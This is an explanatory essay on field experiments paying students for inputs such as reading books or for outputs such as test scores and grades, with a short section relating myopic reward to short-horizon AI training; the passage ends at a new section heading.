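# Rewarding Effort or Results: What Student Incentive Experiments Suggest for Short-Horizon AI

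## Paying for the work or for the result

Student incentive programmes give school or university students money or goods. Some pay for things students do, such as reading a book or attending class, and others pay for a test score or a grade. Since the 2000s economists have tested these programmes in field experiments, randomly choosing which schools, classes or students get the offer and comparing them with the rest. The results vary a good deal from place to place, and economists still disagree about which kind of payment works better.

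The most common advice from this research is to pay for the work. It owes much to the economist Roland Fryer's *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement*. Fryer paid students for reading books in Dallas, for test scores in New York and for course grades in Chicago, and the effects on state tests were statistically zero in all three cities. An earlier version of the paper concluded that rewards raise achievement when they are given for the things that produce learning, and that rewards for results are not effective. The later version presents this idea as speculation.

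### One classroom, two offers

A class of ten-year-olds might spend six weeks on a unit of arithmetic, working through exercises on tablets and then sitting a test. If the school has a little money for rewards, it could pay a few rupees for every exercise a child finishes or for every question the child gets right on the test. The lessons, exercises and test would be the same either way.

Economists call the exercises an input, meaning something a student does that may produce learning, such as reading, attending or practising. The test score is an output, the measured result. The education production function is the relation between what students and schools put in and what students learn. Hardly anybody knows this relation in detail, and much of the argument depends on that. Both offers in the example are piece rates, which are fixed payments for each unit done, such as $2 a book. A piece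 rate gives every child a reason to do a bit more, whereas a scholarship for the best score or a bonus for passing may mainly motivate children near the top or near the pass mark.

Inputs and outputs can be hard to tell apart. *Incentives for Effort or Outputs?* (Hirshleifer, 2021) tested both kinds of payment in Indian classrooms. Its input payment was for mastering an exercise, which a child did by getting enough answers right. That could fairly be called an intermediate output, but Hirshleifer calls it an input because a child can still learn while doing the exercise, with worked answers and videos available, whereas a test only shows what the child has already learned. Paying for minutes spent would have been a purer input payment but a worse one, since a child can log in and then play with the tablet's camera.

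To compare schemes across different tests, economists convert scores into standard deviations (σ), a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. A gain of 0.1σ moves a middling student from the 50th percentile to roughly the 54th. Economists usually report an intent-to-treat effect, the difference between everyone offered the incentive and everyone not offered it, whether or not they took part. Fryer includes children who never returned the consent form because the offer can change a whole school. Teachers may focus their lessons more sharply, which also benefits children who did not sign up, so a comparison that treated those children as unaffected would be wrong.

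If the same test is used to set rewards and to evaluate the programme, a higher score may only mean that children tried harder on the day, or copied. Careful researchers therefore add a second test, with no reward attached, to see whether children learned more.

### What the student weighs up

Hirshleifer writes the child's decision in one line. The child chooses effort, e, to make this sum as large as possible:

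p_m·h(e) + p_y·f(h(e)) − c(e)

Here h(e) is the mastery a child gains from the exercises by putting in effort e, and f is the production function, which turns mastery into a test score. The school pays p_m for each unit of mastery and p_y for each mark on the test. The burden of effort, c(e), includes tedium and giving up whatever the child would rather be doing. What the child knew beforehand also matters, but the offer cannot change it. A school that pays only for exercises sets p_y to zero, and one that pays only for the test sets p_m to zero.

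The child keeps working up to the point where a little more effort costs as much as it brings in:

h′(e) × [p_m + p_y·f′(h)] = c′(e)

The dash means "the extra amount from a little more". The payer controls only the prices inside the square bracket. A rupee offered for mastery counts in full there, while a rupee offered for marks is multiplied by f′, the number of marks that another unit of mastery adds. If mastering one more exercise adds half a mark, a patient child who knows f will respond equally to 2 rupees a mark and 1 rupee an exercise. Exercise pay gives the stronger incentive whenever p_m is larger than p_y·f′(h). Hirshleifer also assumes that f flattens out, so the twentieth exercise adds less to the score than the first did, and the incentive from test pay weakens as the child improves.

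Nothing so far favours paying for inputs over paying for results. If a child is patient and well informed, the school could pay for either and adjust the price until the effort was the same. The case for paying for inputs depends on the child being impatient or poorly informed.

Suppose a girl would practise for an evening if she were paid more than 3 rupees right away, and the practice will add 5 rupees to what she earns on a test in five weeks. If she values money in five weeks as much as money today, she practises. If she values later money only half as much, the 5 rupees are worth 2.5 to her now, and she doesn't practise. She does practise if the school pays her the 5 rupees right away for the practice itself.

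Economists call this present bias, giving extra weight to what happens now over anything later. A steadily impatient person discounts next week against today by the same proportion as the week after against next week, but a present-biased person discounts much more steeply when one of the dates is today. Hirshleifer classified children by this test, comparing their choices between now and seven days with their choices between seven and fourteen days. If the girl in the example is asked today whether she will practise next Monday, both the effort and the reward lie in the future, so she halves both, compares 1.5 with 2.5, and sincerely plans to work. On Monday the effort counts in full, at 3, while the reward still counts as 2.5, so she puts off practising again.

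Paying the student more for her test result would also get her to study, but it is more expensive because she needs more than 6 if the money comes in five weeks and only more than 3 if it comes today.

A boy in the same class has no trouble waiting but doubts that practice does much. The true gain is 5 and he believes it is 2, so he too skips the exercises when the school pays only for test results. The school could tell him the true gain, but he may not believe it. Hirshleifer cites an experiment in which college students failed to recognise the better of two study methods even after trying it. Paying for the exercise itself avoids this problem, because the boy can see that 5 is more than 3 without knowing f. Ignorance of f and lack of self-control are two of the four explanations that Fryer considers for the results in the three American cities. The other two are missing help from teachers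 or parents and the role of luck in test scores.

In both cases the school has taken over a judgement that the child was making badly, so it has to make that judgement well. Suppose it pays the girl 5 to copy out sums that are already solved, which teaches her nothing, so f′ is zero. She values the effort of copying at 3, so she copies, and the school has paid for work that produced no learning. Under test pay she would have learned nothing either, but the school would have spent nothing, since a child who knew that copying was useless would not have done it.

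### The case for paying for results

The older literature on pay, which studies workplaces, tends to favour paying for output. Lazear (1986), in *Incentive Contracts*, compares pay that depends only on input, such as a salary, with pay that depends only on output, which is the only kind he calls a piece rate. He grants that paying for effort would be ideal if an employer could observe it directly, say by counting the calories a worker burns. It would even suit workers who dislike risk, because bad luck with the output would not affect their pay. But employers can usually observe only hours, and an hourly wage gives people a reason to put in the hours but not to work hard during them.

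Schools have the same trouble, since a child can sit in front of an open book for an hour and take in nothing. *Leveraging Technology to Incentivize Student Effort in India*, a summary of Hirshleifer's trial by J-PAL, a research centre for randomised experiments, attributes the tradition of paying students for scores to the cost of monitoring effort. Software has lowered that cost, at least for work on a screen, where a tablet logs every answer.

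Some jobs pay more for results than others, partly because their output is easier to measure. *Personnel Economics* (Lazear and Shaw, 2007) cites a survey in which bonuses made up over 40 percent of pay for salespeople, whose sales are easy to count, and less than 2 percent for nurses. Its comparison of bankers is closer to the student's situation. A hedge fund learns fairly soon how a trader has done and pays accordingly. A bank's loans take years to turn out well or badly, so the bank pays its loan officers for hours at the desk, even though the results can eventually be measured.

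The payer may also pick the wrong input. Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, imagines a construction company with projects in Canada and Armenia. The company knows how business works in Canada, so headquarters makes most of the decisions, monitors the manager and pays a salary with a small bonus. In Armenia it doesn't know what a good manager should do, so it leaves the decisions to the manager and ties pay to the project's profit. By the same logic, a school that doesn't know whether reading, drilling or asking the teacher for help would raise scores should pay for the score and let the child decide how to raise it.

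The workplace argument carries over to a classroom only if the child knows more than the school does. Prendergast's Armenian manager has information that headquarters lacks. A ten-year-old may also have some, about which topics are confusing or when concentration runs out, but probably knows less than a teacher about how children learn arithmetic. I think this is the argument's weakest point for schools, though it could well be stronger for university students. Prendergast adds that the output must be hard to fake. If the Armenian accounts are easy to doctor, the advantage of paying on profit can disappear.

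Paying for any one thing also pulls effort away from whatever goes unpaid. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use the example of teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. Critics expected these teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when unmeasured tasks compete for the same time and attention, the best contract can be a flat wage with no incentive. They also mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography classes answers to the state test to improve her own rating. The problem applies to output pay when the test is narrow, and to input pay when the school rewards only one of several activities. In Hirshleifer's version, the score depends on both mastery of the exercises and attention to the teacher, so paying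 for the exercises alone may increase mastery but reduce attention.

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by their distortion and risk. Distortion is, roughly, how far pursuing the measure leads a person away from what the payer wants, and risk is how much the measure varies for reasons outside the person's control. A count of finished exercises carries little risk but can be badly distorted. A test score is normally closer to what the school wants, but a child who slept badly or got an unlucky set of questions loses money through no fault of his own.

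Students, like workers, also differ in ability. Lazear sees it as a major advantage of output pay that more able workers choose to do more and earn more, without the firm having to sort them. Hickman, List and colleagues (2020) ran a field experiment in three school districts to separate how efficiently adolescents turn study into results from how motivated they are to study. If one child masters long division in five exercises and another needs thirty, a flat price per exercise pays the first child for practice that no longer teaches anything, while test pay lets each child stop when more practice would no longer raise their pay.

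Paying for the result also means the school doesn't have to guess p_m. To set p_m at the right level, the school needs to know f, and Hirshleifer acknowledges that neither students nor policymakers can normally see it, even after an experiment. The Indian trial instead assumed a straight-line relation with a slope of one and gave both schemes the same maximum payout. Estimating f properly would have taken an earlier and larger experiment with randomly varied prices, and the estimate might not have held for other children or other units of the course.

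### Short-horizon AI systems

Developers train many AI systems by giving each action a numerical score, called reward, and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A short-horizon, or myopic, AI system is trained to maximise the reward from the current step or a short window and to ignore later reward. In the example, such a system would give later pay a weight of zero instead of the girl's one half.

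Software does not find practice tedious, so the 3 now stands for the reward that the system forgoes by taking a preparatory step when another action would score at once. The 5 units of reward arrive after the window closes, so they are multiplied by zero, and the system skips the preparatory step. The girl would have practised for a prize of 7 in five weeks, but no prize that arrives after the window closes, even 7,000, would change the system's choice.

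An agent may skip useful work even when it knows the work would help. In Lazear's farming example, a tenant knows that fertiliser would improve next year's harvest but doesn't buy any, because he can move to another plot once the soil gives out. Lazear's remedy is to sell him the land, so that the later harvests are his. The equivalent for an AI system would be to lengthen its horizon. A developer who wants to keep the horizon short has to reward the system directly for work that helps later. One way to do that is approval reward, in which an overseer (the person or model that judges the system's steps) rewards each step according to an estimate of how much it will help later.

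## Dallas, New York and Chicago: books, tests and grades

Fryer ran the three trials during the 2007–08 and 2008–09 school years, in big-city districts where most students were black or Hispanic and came from poor families. The trials covered 203 schools and about 27,000 students, roughly half of whom were offered payment, and each lasted one school year. In each city, Fryer randomly drew 10,000 ways of dividing the schools that volunteered and used the one in which the paying and non-paying schools looked most alike.

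The researchers randomized whole schools because paying some children in a grade and not their classmates would have been politically awkward, and teachers might have given the unpaid children treats of their own. This makes the results less precise than if they had randomized the 27,000 students individually. Children in one school share teachers and a neighbourhood, so precision depends largely on the number of schools, and Dallas and Chicago had only about forty each.

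### Three offers

In Dallas, second graders (seven- and eight-year-olds) earned $2 for each book they read, up to twenty books a semester. A child picked any book at the right level from the school's stock, read it in free time, and then took a short computer quiz in the library. Children had one attempt at each quiz and needed 80 percent to earn the $2. Like Hirshleifer's payment for mastering an exercise, this rewarded an input and checked that it had been done. Teachers added up the passed quizzes three times a year, and each child got a cheque. The average child earned $13.81 over the year, out of a possible $80. The quizzes came from a commercial program called Accelerated Reader, so the Dallas trial tested the money and the software together. Fryer cites two earlier experiments that found little or no clear benefit from the software alone.

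New York paid fourth graders (nine or ten years old) and seventh graders (twelve or thirteen) for their results on ten interim tests that the city already gave to every student. A fourth grader got $5 for finishing a test, and the payment rose evenly with the score, up to $25 for a perfect one. The rates for seventh graders were double. Payments came five times a year, and in total fourth graders earned an average of about $139 and seventh graders about $232.

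Chicago paid ninth graders (aged about fourteen) for their grades in English, maths, science, social science and gym, which was included because about 22 percent of ninth graders had failed it the year before. Every five weeks an A earned $50, a B $35, a C $20 and a D nothing. Students who failed any of the five courses got no money for the others until they made up the failed one. The school paid half the money immediately, and Fryer's team held the other half until the student graduated from high school. A student with an A therefore got $25 within weeks and would get another $25 more than three years later, which is a poor way to pay anyone who puts too little weight on the future. The average student still earned about $696, about fifty times the Dallas figure.

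In New York and Chicago, about nine in ten students showed on short quizzes that they understood the programme's terms, so confusion about the offer is unlikely to explain much of the results.

### Results on the unpaid tests

None of the three schemes paid students for their results on the tests that Fryer used to judge the schemes. In Dallas these were the spring achievement tests, in English for children in regular classes and in Spanish for children in bilingual classes. In New York they were the state tests in reading and maths, and in Chicago a tenth-grade test called PLAN, which prepares students for a college entrance exam. The table gives the intent-to-treat effects in σ, with standard errors in brackets. The true effect usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate.

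| | Reading | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 2nd grade (books) | 0.012 (0.069) | 0.079 (0.086) |
| New York, 4th grade (tests) | −0.026 (0.034) | 0.062 (0.047) |
| New York, 7th grade (tests) | 0.004 (0.017) | −0.031 (0.037) |
| Chicago, 9th grade (grades) | −0.006 (0.028) | −0.010 (0.023) |
| All three cities | −0.008 (0.018) | 0.008 (0.022) |

The introduction to Fryer's article swaps the two seventh-grade figures, and the ones here come from its main results table.

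Every estimate is within two standard errors of zero, which is what "statistically zero" means, but some are much more precise than others. For seventh-grade reading in New York, the plausible range is about −0.03σ to 0.04σ, so a useful gain is unlikely. For reading in Dallas, it is about −0.13σ to 0.15σ, so the programme could have been harmful or very good. The combined estimate is fairly precise, but only about one in seven of its students were in Dallas, so it mostly reflects paying for scores and grades. These trials measured the effect of paying for books, the only input scheme of the three, least precisely.

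Fryer designed the trials to detect effects of 0.15σ or more, but smaller effects could still be worthwhile. He calculated that a gain of only 0.0006σ in Dallas would earn a five percent return, because the programme cost so little. In Chicago, the same return would require a gain of 0.016σ. A trial with forty schools is too small to detect gains like these, so a programme with no detectable effect could still be cheap and slightly useful.

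### Results on what the money paid for

An incentive could fail by not changing what students do, or by changing what they do without improving what they learn. New York looks like the first kind of failure. Fryer had scores for four of the ten paid tests, two in winter and two in summer, which gives eight estimates across the two grades. Seven were negative and the other was zero. The largest fall was −0.115σ (standard error 0.047), in seventh-grade maths in the summer. Students didn't show even the gain they might have made by trying harder on the day of the test.

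Chicago's students did respond a little. Their average grade in the five courses rose by 0.093σ (standard error 0.057) and their attendance by 0.152σ (0.082). They also earned about two more course credits (1.979, standard error 1.169), which is half a course. All three estimates are less than two standard errors from zero. If the gains are real, they still didn't carry over to PLAN, but they would have been hard to detect there. Fryer says the test is only loosely related to what happens in class, and students took it about four months after the programme ended.

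Children in the paying Dallas schools read about twelve books each during the year, but Fryer could not find out how many the other children read. So nobody knows whether the $2 payments led to ten extra books per child or to none. This is a large gap in the evidence for a scheme that people often cite as proof that paying for reading works.

Fryer also looked for crowding out, a fall in unpaid work or learning caused by the payments. He surveyed students on how hard they worked at school and how much they enjoyed it, and the average effects across the cities were close to zero (−0.006σ for effort and −0.017σ for enjoyment). This is mildly reassuring, but students in Chicago returned fewer than four in ten surveys, and in New York the return rate was 58 percent in schools that paid students and 27 percent in the others. Fryer adds that programmes that barely changed behaviour may be a weak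 test of whether rewards reduce a child's interest.

### English books and Spanish tests

The Dallas average combines a gain for one group of children with a loss for another. About half the second graders were in bilingual classes and took their tests in Spanish. Fryer grouped the children by the test they had taken the year before, so the programme could not have affected who was in which group. In reading, the English-test group gained 0.173σ (0.069) and the Spanish-test group lost 0.118σ (0.104). Grouping the children by school records of who was still learning English gives a similar split. Fluent speakers gained 0.221σ (0.068) and learners lost 0.164σ (0.095).

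The gain is the only clear effect in the article, and chance could explain the loss. When a researcher compares many subgroups, one or two will look impressive by luck, but Fryer reports in the 2010 working paper that his findings survived corrections for this. The two Dallas groups had similar results in maths, at 0.071σ and 0.076σ, so whatever happened to the Spanish-test group seems to have been related to language.

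Fryer argues that paying children to read books in English displaced academic Spanish, the formal language of their lessons and tests. Children in bilingual classes read 15.3 books on average, 6.4 of them in English, while children in regular classes read 9.9. Bilingual classes got 90 percent of their teaching in Spanish, and the weakest readers got extra help in Spanish. Fryer also cites research suggesting that introducing English to children who are struggling in Spanish can set back their academic Spanish. The losses fit this explanation. Among bilingual-class children who took part, the bottom third fell by 0.370σ (0.156) in comprehension and 0.559σ (0.137) in vocabulary, and the rest changed very little.

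The obvious weakness is that these children also read 8.9 books in Spanish. Without a count from the other schools, we can't tell whether the money reduced or increased their Spanish reading. Fryer says a proper test would pay children to read Spanish books, but he did not run one. Any harm also seems to have faded, since the effect on Spanish reading was 0.002σ (0.064) a year later. By then, the gain for the English-test group had roughly halved, to 0.088σ (0.080).

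If the explanation is right, the same payment per book, in the same schools, helped some children and set others back, because English books were a good input for one group and a poor one for the other. A reward tied to a Spanish test would have given children a reason to choose Spanish books. Paying for any book gave them no such reason, and the schools had not worked out beforehand how the books would affect children who were still learning to read in Spanish.

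### Four explanations

Fryer then asks why paying for books might have worked better than paying for scores or grades, at least for students tested in English. Here he takes the estimates at face value and calls the discussion speculative. He considers four explanations, which are not mutually exclusive and each have some support.

**Students don't know how to raise their scores.** The best evidence comes from New York, where seven researchers observed twelve students and their families, along with ten classrooms, during the 2008–09 school year. The children liked the programme a lot. When one school asked its students to propose a new school law, they voted almost unanimously to have paid tests every day. After each of the ten tests, the researchers asked the students what they could do to earn more next time, and all of them struggled to answer. They talked about reading the questions more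 carefully, not racing to finish, and checking that they had entered their answers properly. Nobody mentioned reading the textbook, studying harder, doing homework or asking a teacher for help. One girl came closest when she said it would be nice to have a tutor.

Fryer's working paper also describes two focus groups in Chicago, with thirteen students in all. The students had come to school more, listened more and handed in more homework, then stopped trying when their quiz and test results didn't improve. When the researchers asked what else they could have done, such as reading books or reviewing homework before a test, one girl replied, "I never thought about it."

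These interviews involved only about two dozen students. The New York question was about the next test, which tends to invite answers about test-taking. The Chicago students knew some sensible things to do and did them for a while. They complained that the work brought no visible result, which could just as well mean that they gave up too soon or needed better teaching.

**Students know what to do but can't make themselves do it.** The girl in the arithmetic example has this problem. Fryer points out that children in Dallas got immediate feedback from each quiz.

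However, the payment dates don't fit the impatience explanation well. Dallas paid least often, three times a year, compared with five times in New York and every five weeks in Chicago. A seven-year-old who read a book in October might wait weeks or months for the $2. If impatience about money were the main obstacle, Dallas should have struggled most, unless passing a quiz was a reward in itself. Chicago students probably also had daily feedback from their teachers through homework and quizzes. To check the explanation, Fryer suggests measuring students' patience before a trial and seeing whether the advantage of paying for inputs is smaller among the patient ones. He also suggests testing and paying students every day. Hirshleifer measured present bias in India, which makes a version of the first check possible.

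**Effort may need help from other people.** Studying harder may do little for a student with a weak teacher or no help at home, whereas a second grader can read a library book alone. Fryer could check part of this in New York, where the city rated teachers by value added, meaning how much better their students did than their earlier scores and circumstances would predict. If students needed good teachers to benefit from extra effort, the offer should have worked better in those teachers' classes. In fourth-grade maths it did, with an effect of 0.135σ (0.069) under teachers in the top half and 0.046σ (0.077) under the rest. In fourth-grade reading and both seventh-grade subjects, the estimate was lower under the better teachers. The ratings covered only about 43 percent of the students and the standard errors are large, so these results give the explanation very little support but don't rule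 it out.

Family background offers a bit more evidence for the explanation. New York seventh graders whose families earned too much for free school lunches gained 0.138σ (0.055) in reading, while those who qualified for them gained nothing. Fryer thought in 2010 that this sort of gap was the best evidence, since better-off parents may be more able to help. He also describes a girl who came home with $30 in test earnings and whose grandmother told her, "But Jimmy next door won more than you!" But the pattern reverses in fourth-grade reading and is missing in Chicago. Fryer declined to guess whether the explanation was right.

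Test scores depend too much on luck. If students believe that scores are mostly luck, a reward for scores gives them little reason to work. The New York computer tests got harder as a child answered correctly, so they could quickly reach material that the class had not covered, and some students complained to their teachers. Fryer notes that books involve the least luck, then grades, then test scores, and that the effects shrink in the same order.

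That ordering covers only three cities, and it depends on which effects one compares. It holds for the outcomes the schemes paid for, since grades rose in Chicago and paid test scores fell in New York, but on unpaid tests the effects in both cities were about zero. Luck also shouldn't matter much under New York's pay schedule. Each extra mark was worth the same amount, so unlucky questions lowered a child's total but not the value of the next right answer. The chance of bad luck would discourage a child who dislikes risk, but the sums were small, and Fryer finds it puzzling that students wouldn't at least do things that very probably help, such as reading. He says that if the problem is that students don't know what raises their scores, the luck explanation is the same as ignorance of the production function, meaning how effort turns into achievement.

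Of the four explanations, ignorance seems the most plausible, mainly because it is the only one that anyone investigated by asking students. The trials were not designed to distinguish between them, and the differences to be explained are themselves uncertain.

### From working paper to policy advice

In his working paper of April 2010, Fryer made the stronger claim that paying for inputs works and paying for results doesn't. He based this partly on a fourth city, Washington, where middle-school students earned money for attendance, good behaviour and three other inputs. Two cities had then paid for inputs and two for results, and the input cities seemed to do better.

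Unlike this version, the 2011 article omits the Washington experiment. Fryer, Devi and Holden (2012), in *Vertical versus Horizontal Incentives in Education*, reported it together with a later trial in Houston. Fryer had already written in 2010 that much depended on how one interpreted the Washington results, which were only marginally significant.

Fryer also changed how he analyzed Dallas. In 2010 he reported the English and Spanish tests separately because he judged their score distributions too different to combine. The main result was a large gain in reading comprehension, 0.180σ (0.075), for the English-test group. In 2011 he combined the tests from the same experiment for the main result and got 0.012σ, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Both choices are defensible. The combined estimate is the effect a district would get by offering $2 a book to everyone, while the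 separate one is more useful to a district that wants to know whether reading helps children in regular classes.

By 2011 Fryer was asking readers not to generalize the results beyond these schemes. In September of that year, *The Power and Pitfalls of Education Incentives* (Allan and Fryer, 2011) gave policymakers ten dos and don'ts. The first was to pay for inputs, not outputs, especially with younger children.

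Their list of results gives the Dallas children's gain on the English test and, directly below it, a loss of 0.165σ (0.090) on the Spanish test. In their summary, they write that paying students to read books produces large gains in comprehension, but they leave out the loss. The list also includes programmes in rural Ohio and Kenya that rewarded test scores and raised them, which is hard to reconcile with a flat rule against paying for outputs.

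Allan and Fryer add warnings to their rule. They recall that when they told a senior official in Washington that paying $2 a book had worked, the official immediately proposed non-financial rewards for homework. They point out that paying for general homework was not effective in their own experiments. They had "absolutely no confidence" that a programme with several changes would give similar results in any city. They also suspected that good behaviour, attendance and handing in homework of any quality might be the wrong things to pay for.

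With these warnings, the advice becomes "pay for inputs that you have good reason to think produce learning". This is sound but harder to follow, because the school must know the production function that the students supposedly don't know. The simpler version has lasted longer. The Hamilton Project, the Brookings Institution policy group that published the advice, still describes input incentives on its website as the best direction for future programmes.

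The 2010 abstract is also still in circulation. SSRN, an online library of working papers, shows a revision dated 11 June 2026 for the paper Fryer posted there. The abstract and the April 2010 date of writing are the same as before, and the entry doesn't list any changes. There is no sign that the revision added new results or returned to the stronger claim, but a reader who finds this entry first will see that claim under a recent date.

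### Why the cities can't settle it

Randomisation makes comparisons within each city fair. In Dallas, for example, only chance determined which schools paid for books. Cities were not randomly assigned to pay for books or for test scores, so a comparison between Dallas and New York also reflects any other differences between them.

The trials in the three cities differed in many ways besides what they paid students for. The Dallas children were at least two years younger than any in the other trials. They took their reading test in May, at the end of the programme, while New York's state tests came in January and March, before the payments had finished. Chicago's test came after the summer holiday. Dallas used reading software. Chicago held back half the money and could cancel a student's whole payment over a single failed course. Any of these differences might account for a gap in results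 of a tenth of a standard deviation.

Fryer tried to rule out some of these alternatives. He estimated that a student who improved by 0.25σ would earn about $14 in Dallas and in New York's fourth grade, and over $30 in the other two groups, so larger rewards don't explain why Dallas did better. He also argued that the younger age of the Dallas children can't fully explain the difference, because New York's fourth graders showed no gain. But those fourth graders were both older than the Dallas children and paid for something different, so their result can't show which of the two mattered.

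The difference between the cities is also hard to detect. Compared with New York's fourth graders, the closest in age, the Dallas children as a whole show an advantage in reading of 0.038σ for paying for books. The standard error of that difference is about 0.077, twice as large. The advantage becomes clear only when the half of the Dallas children who took the Spanish test are left out.

Fryer knew that this wasn't the ideal design. He explains in the working paper that newspapers ran four or five articles a day about New York's schools, and that paying children to learn was too sensitive a subject for an experiment with several offers in one city. Each city's government also wanted its own version of the programme. He therefore spread the offers across cities. A direct comparison would randomly assign children of the same age, in the same schools and working on the same lessons, to earn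 money for either the work or the test. Hirshleifer's trial in India used this design.

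## Washington and Houston: five paid inputs against one

Fryer and colleagues call the Washington scheme "horizontal" because it paid only students, for several things. They call the Houston scheme "vertical" because it paid students, parents and teachers, mainly for progress in maths. In Washington, scores rose in both maths and reading. In Houston, students did far more maths practice, but their maths scores rose only slightly and their scores in other subjects fell.

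### What the Washington schools paid for

Thirty-four of Washington's thirty-five schools with middle grades volunteered, and the researchers randomly chose seventeen to pay their students. Two never took part, because one declined and the other missed a 24-hour deadline to reply. Fryer and colleagues still count both as paying schools, which keeps the comparison fair but probably slightly understates the programme's effect in the schools that ran it. The programme lasted two school years, from 2008 to 2010, and covered sixth to eighth graders, who are about eleven to fourteen years old.

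Every school had to pay for attendance and behaviour. In the first year each school also picked three other measures, with advice from the research team. Michelle Rhee, who ran the city's schools, and several principals believed that schools knew things about what to reward that the researchers didn't. This resembles Prendergast's argument for leaving decisions to whoever has the information, except that the school made the choice, not the student.

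Every two weeks, students could earn up to ten points on each measure at $2 a point, for a maximum of $100 per period and $1,500 a year. Rhee had asked for generous payments so that the program could compete with the money local gangs offered. The average student earned about $533 in the first year and $698 in the second, compared with less than $14 for the Dallas second graders.

Many of the five measures were outputs, although the paper describes them all as inputs. In the first year, twelve of the fifteen schools paid for homework and nine for wearing the uniform, while thirteen paid for grades, tests or other assessments. Shaw Middle School used all three of its choices on course grades. In the second year, every school had to pay for short tests as well. After the first four pay periods, a student could earn up to $35 for an academic measure such as tests or grades, but only $10 each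 for attendance, behaviour and uniform. Five schools had chosen grades and uniform as their own measures, so $70 of every $100 available there depended on tests and grades. The Washington results are therefore evidence for paying for a mixture of work and results, and can't show that paying for work alone would have done as well.

### Small changes in behaviour, larger ones in scores

The table shows each scheme's effects on what it paid for, and then on tests that earned the students no money. Standard errors are in brackets, and "points" means percentage points.

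| | Washington (two years pooled) | Houston (one year) |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for: | | |
| Attendance rate | +0.18 points (0.20) | |
| Students with a recorded offence | −3.2 points (0.8) | |
| Students who say they do most homework | +8.7 points (1.6) | |
| Maths objectives mastered | | +1.083σ (0.032) |
| Parent conferences attended | | +1.55 (0.10) |
| Not paid for: | | |
| State maths test | +0.139σ (0.020) | +0.076σ (0.025) |
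| State reading test | +0.146σ (0.020) | −0.039σ (0.027) |
| Stanford 10 maths | | +0.026σ (0.022) |
| Stanford 10 reading | | −0.044σ (0.023) |
| Stanford 10 science | | −0.085σ (0.028) |
| Stanford 10 social studies | | −0.055σ (0.025) |

The Stanford 10 is a national test that Houston gives for information only, with little riding on the result.

In Washington, the attendance payments barely changed the official attendance rate. The estimated effect of 0.18 points, about a third of a school day per year, is smaller than its standard error. The paper's introduction says that paid students were 1 percent more likely to attend, which this table doesn't support. Fryer and colleagues note that schools took the register at ten, while the money rewarded being on time, especially for the first class. A student who used to arrive at half past nine could have become punctual without changing the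 official figure. In a survey, paid students were 5.8 points more likely to reject the statement that they didn't care about being on time. Still, the result is a reason for caution about schemes that pay for attendance alone.

The 28 percent reduction in offences that the introduction reports is an average of opposite effects in the two years. About 11 percent of students in the unpaid schools had a recorded offence. The share in paying schools was 8.6 percentage points lower in the first year and 5.1 points higher in the second. Students earned half as much for good behaviour for most of the second year, which might explain a smaller improvement but not a deterioration. The paper offers no explanation for the reversal.

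The homework figure is self-reported, and about a quarter of students didn't return the survey. The survey gains disappeared when the researchers made the worst plausible assumption about the gap in response rates between schools that paid students and schools that didn't. Grades also rose in the first year, by 0.118 points (0.026) on a four-point scale, from an average of 2.34. But teachers assigned the grades, and in many schools they knew that a higher grade would earn the student money.

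The state tests are harder to influence in this way, and their results are the best in any of the American trials so far. About 42 percent of students in the unpaid schools reached the city's proficient level in each subject. The payments raised that share by 7.0 points in maths and 6.3 in reading. The test gains are averages of the results at the end of each year, though the paper describes them as gains per year, and they didn't accumulate. The reading effect fell from 0.179σ after one year to 0.080σ after two, and the maths effect from 0.154σ to 0.109σ. The second-year figures cover only about half as many students, since the oldest had moved on to high school.

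It isn't clear what produced these gains. Students weren't more likely to say they worked hard or pushed themselves, and the changes in behaviour that schools recorded were small or inconsistent. Practice on the short tests and more homework might each explain part of the improvement.

### Paying families and teachers in Houston

Houston's trial lasted one school year, 2010–11. According to the American Economic Association's registry of randomised trials, the researchers invited the 71 elementary schools with the lowest maths results in the district. Sixty signed up, and the researchers dropped the ten largest to save money. They then ranked the remaining fifty by test scores, paired adjacent schools and randomly chose one from each pair to receive payments.

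Fifth graders used a program called Accelerated Math, which tested them at the start of the year and then produced worksheets on the topics where they were weak. A child did a sheet of six questions on paper and scanned it in. A child who got five right could take a short test on the computer at school. Getting four out of five right on that test meant the child had mastered the objective and earned $2. A child who mastered 200 objectives got another $100. Like the Dallas program, which used book quizzes, this one paid for an input and used a short test to verify it.

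Parents also got $2 for each objective their child mastered, as long as they came to at least one meeting with the teacher. They earned $20 per meeting for up to eight meetings in the year, at which teachers showed them how their child was doing. Nobody taught parents how to help with the worksheets. Teachers earned $6 per meeting and could get up to $10,100 for their students' test scores through a district bonus programme. Over the year the average child earned about $227, the average parent $237 and the average teacher $1,116.

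Schools without payments also received the software, so this trial, unlike the Dallas one, does not mix the effect of the payments with that of the software. However, one of these twenty-five schools never started using the software and six stopped during the year, while all the paying schools continued. Some of the difference in objectives mastered therefore comes from schools that were not using it.

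### A higher price per objective

Twice during the year the researchers raised the children's payment without warning and told them it was temporary. At the normal price of $2, children in the paying schools mastered 2.32 objectives a week. They mastered 2.81 a week at $4, over four weeks from mid-February, and 5.79 at $6, during one week at the start of May. Fryer and colleagues summarise this as a price elasticity of 0.73, meaning that a 1 percent increase in the price produces 0.73 percent more work.

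That single number combines two different responses. Doubling the price produced only about a fifth more objectives, while tripling it produced two and a half times as many. One possible reason for the small response at $4 is that the objectives got harder. In February, the month the $4 offer began, Fryer and colleagues raised the minimum level teachers could assign from second grade to fourth grade, which would have held down the count. The $6 offer ran for only a few days, so children could work at a pace they might not have kept up for a month. It also came just before the Stanford 10, when teachers may have been pushing practice anyway.

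All the paying schools got the higher prices at the same time, so the only comparison is with the weeks before, and the effect of the price can't be separated from the effects of anything else that changed. The figures also differ between versions of the paper. An older version, which covers only Houston, reports 3.52 objectives a week at $4 and an elasticity of 0.87. Fryer and colleagues circulated that older text again in 2017 under the newer abstract, so readers may come across either set of numbers.

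But the children clearly responded to money, and at $2 they were doing much less than they could. If the purpose was to get children to master as many objectives as possible, the scheme succeeded.

### Objectives mastered and questions answered

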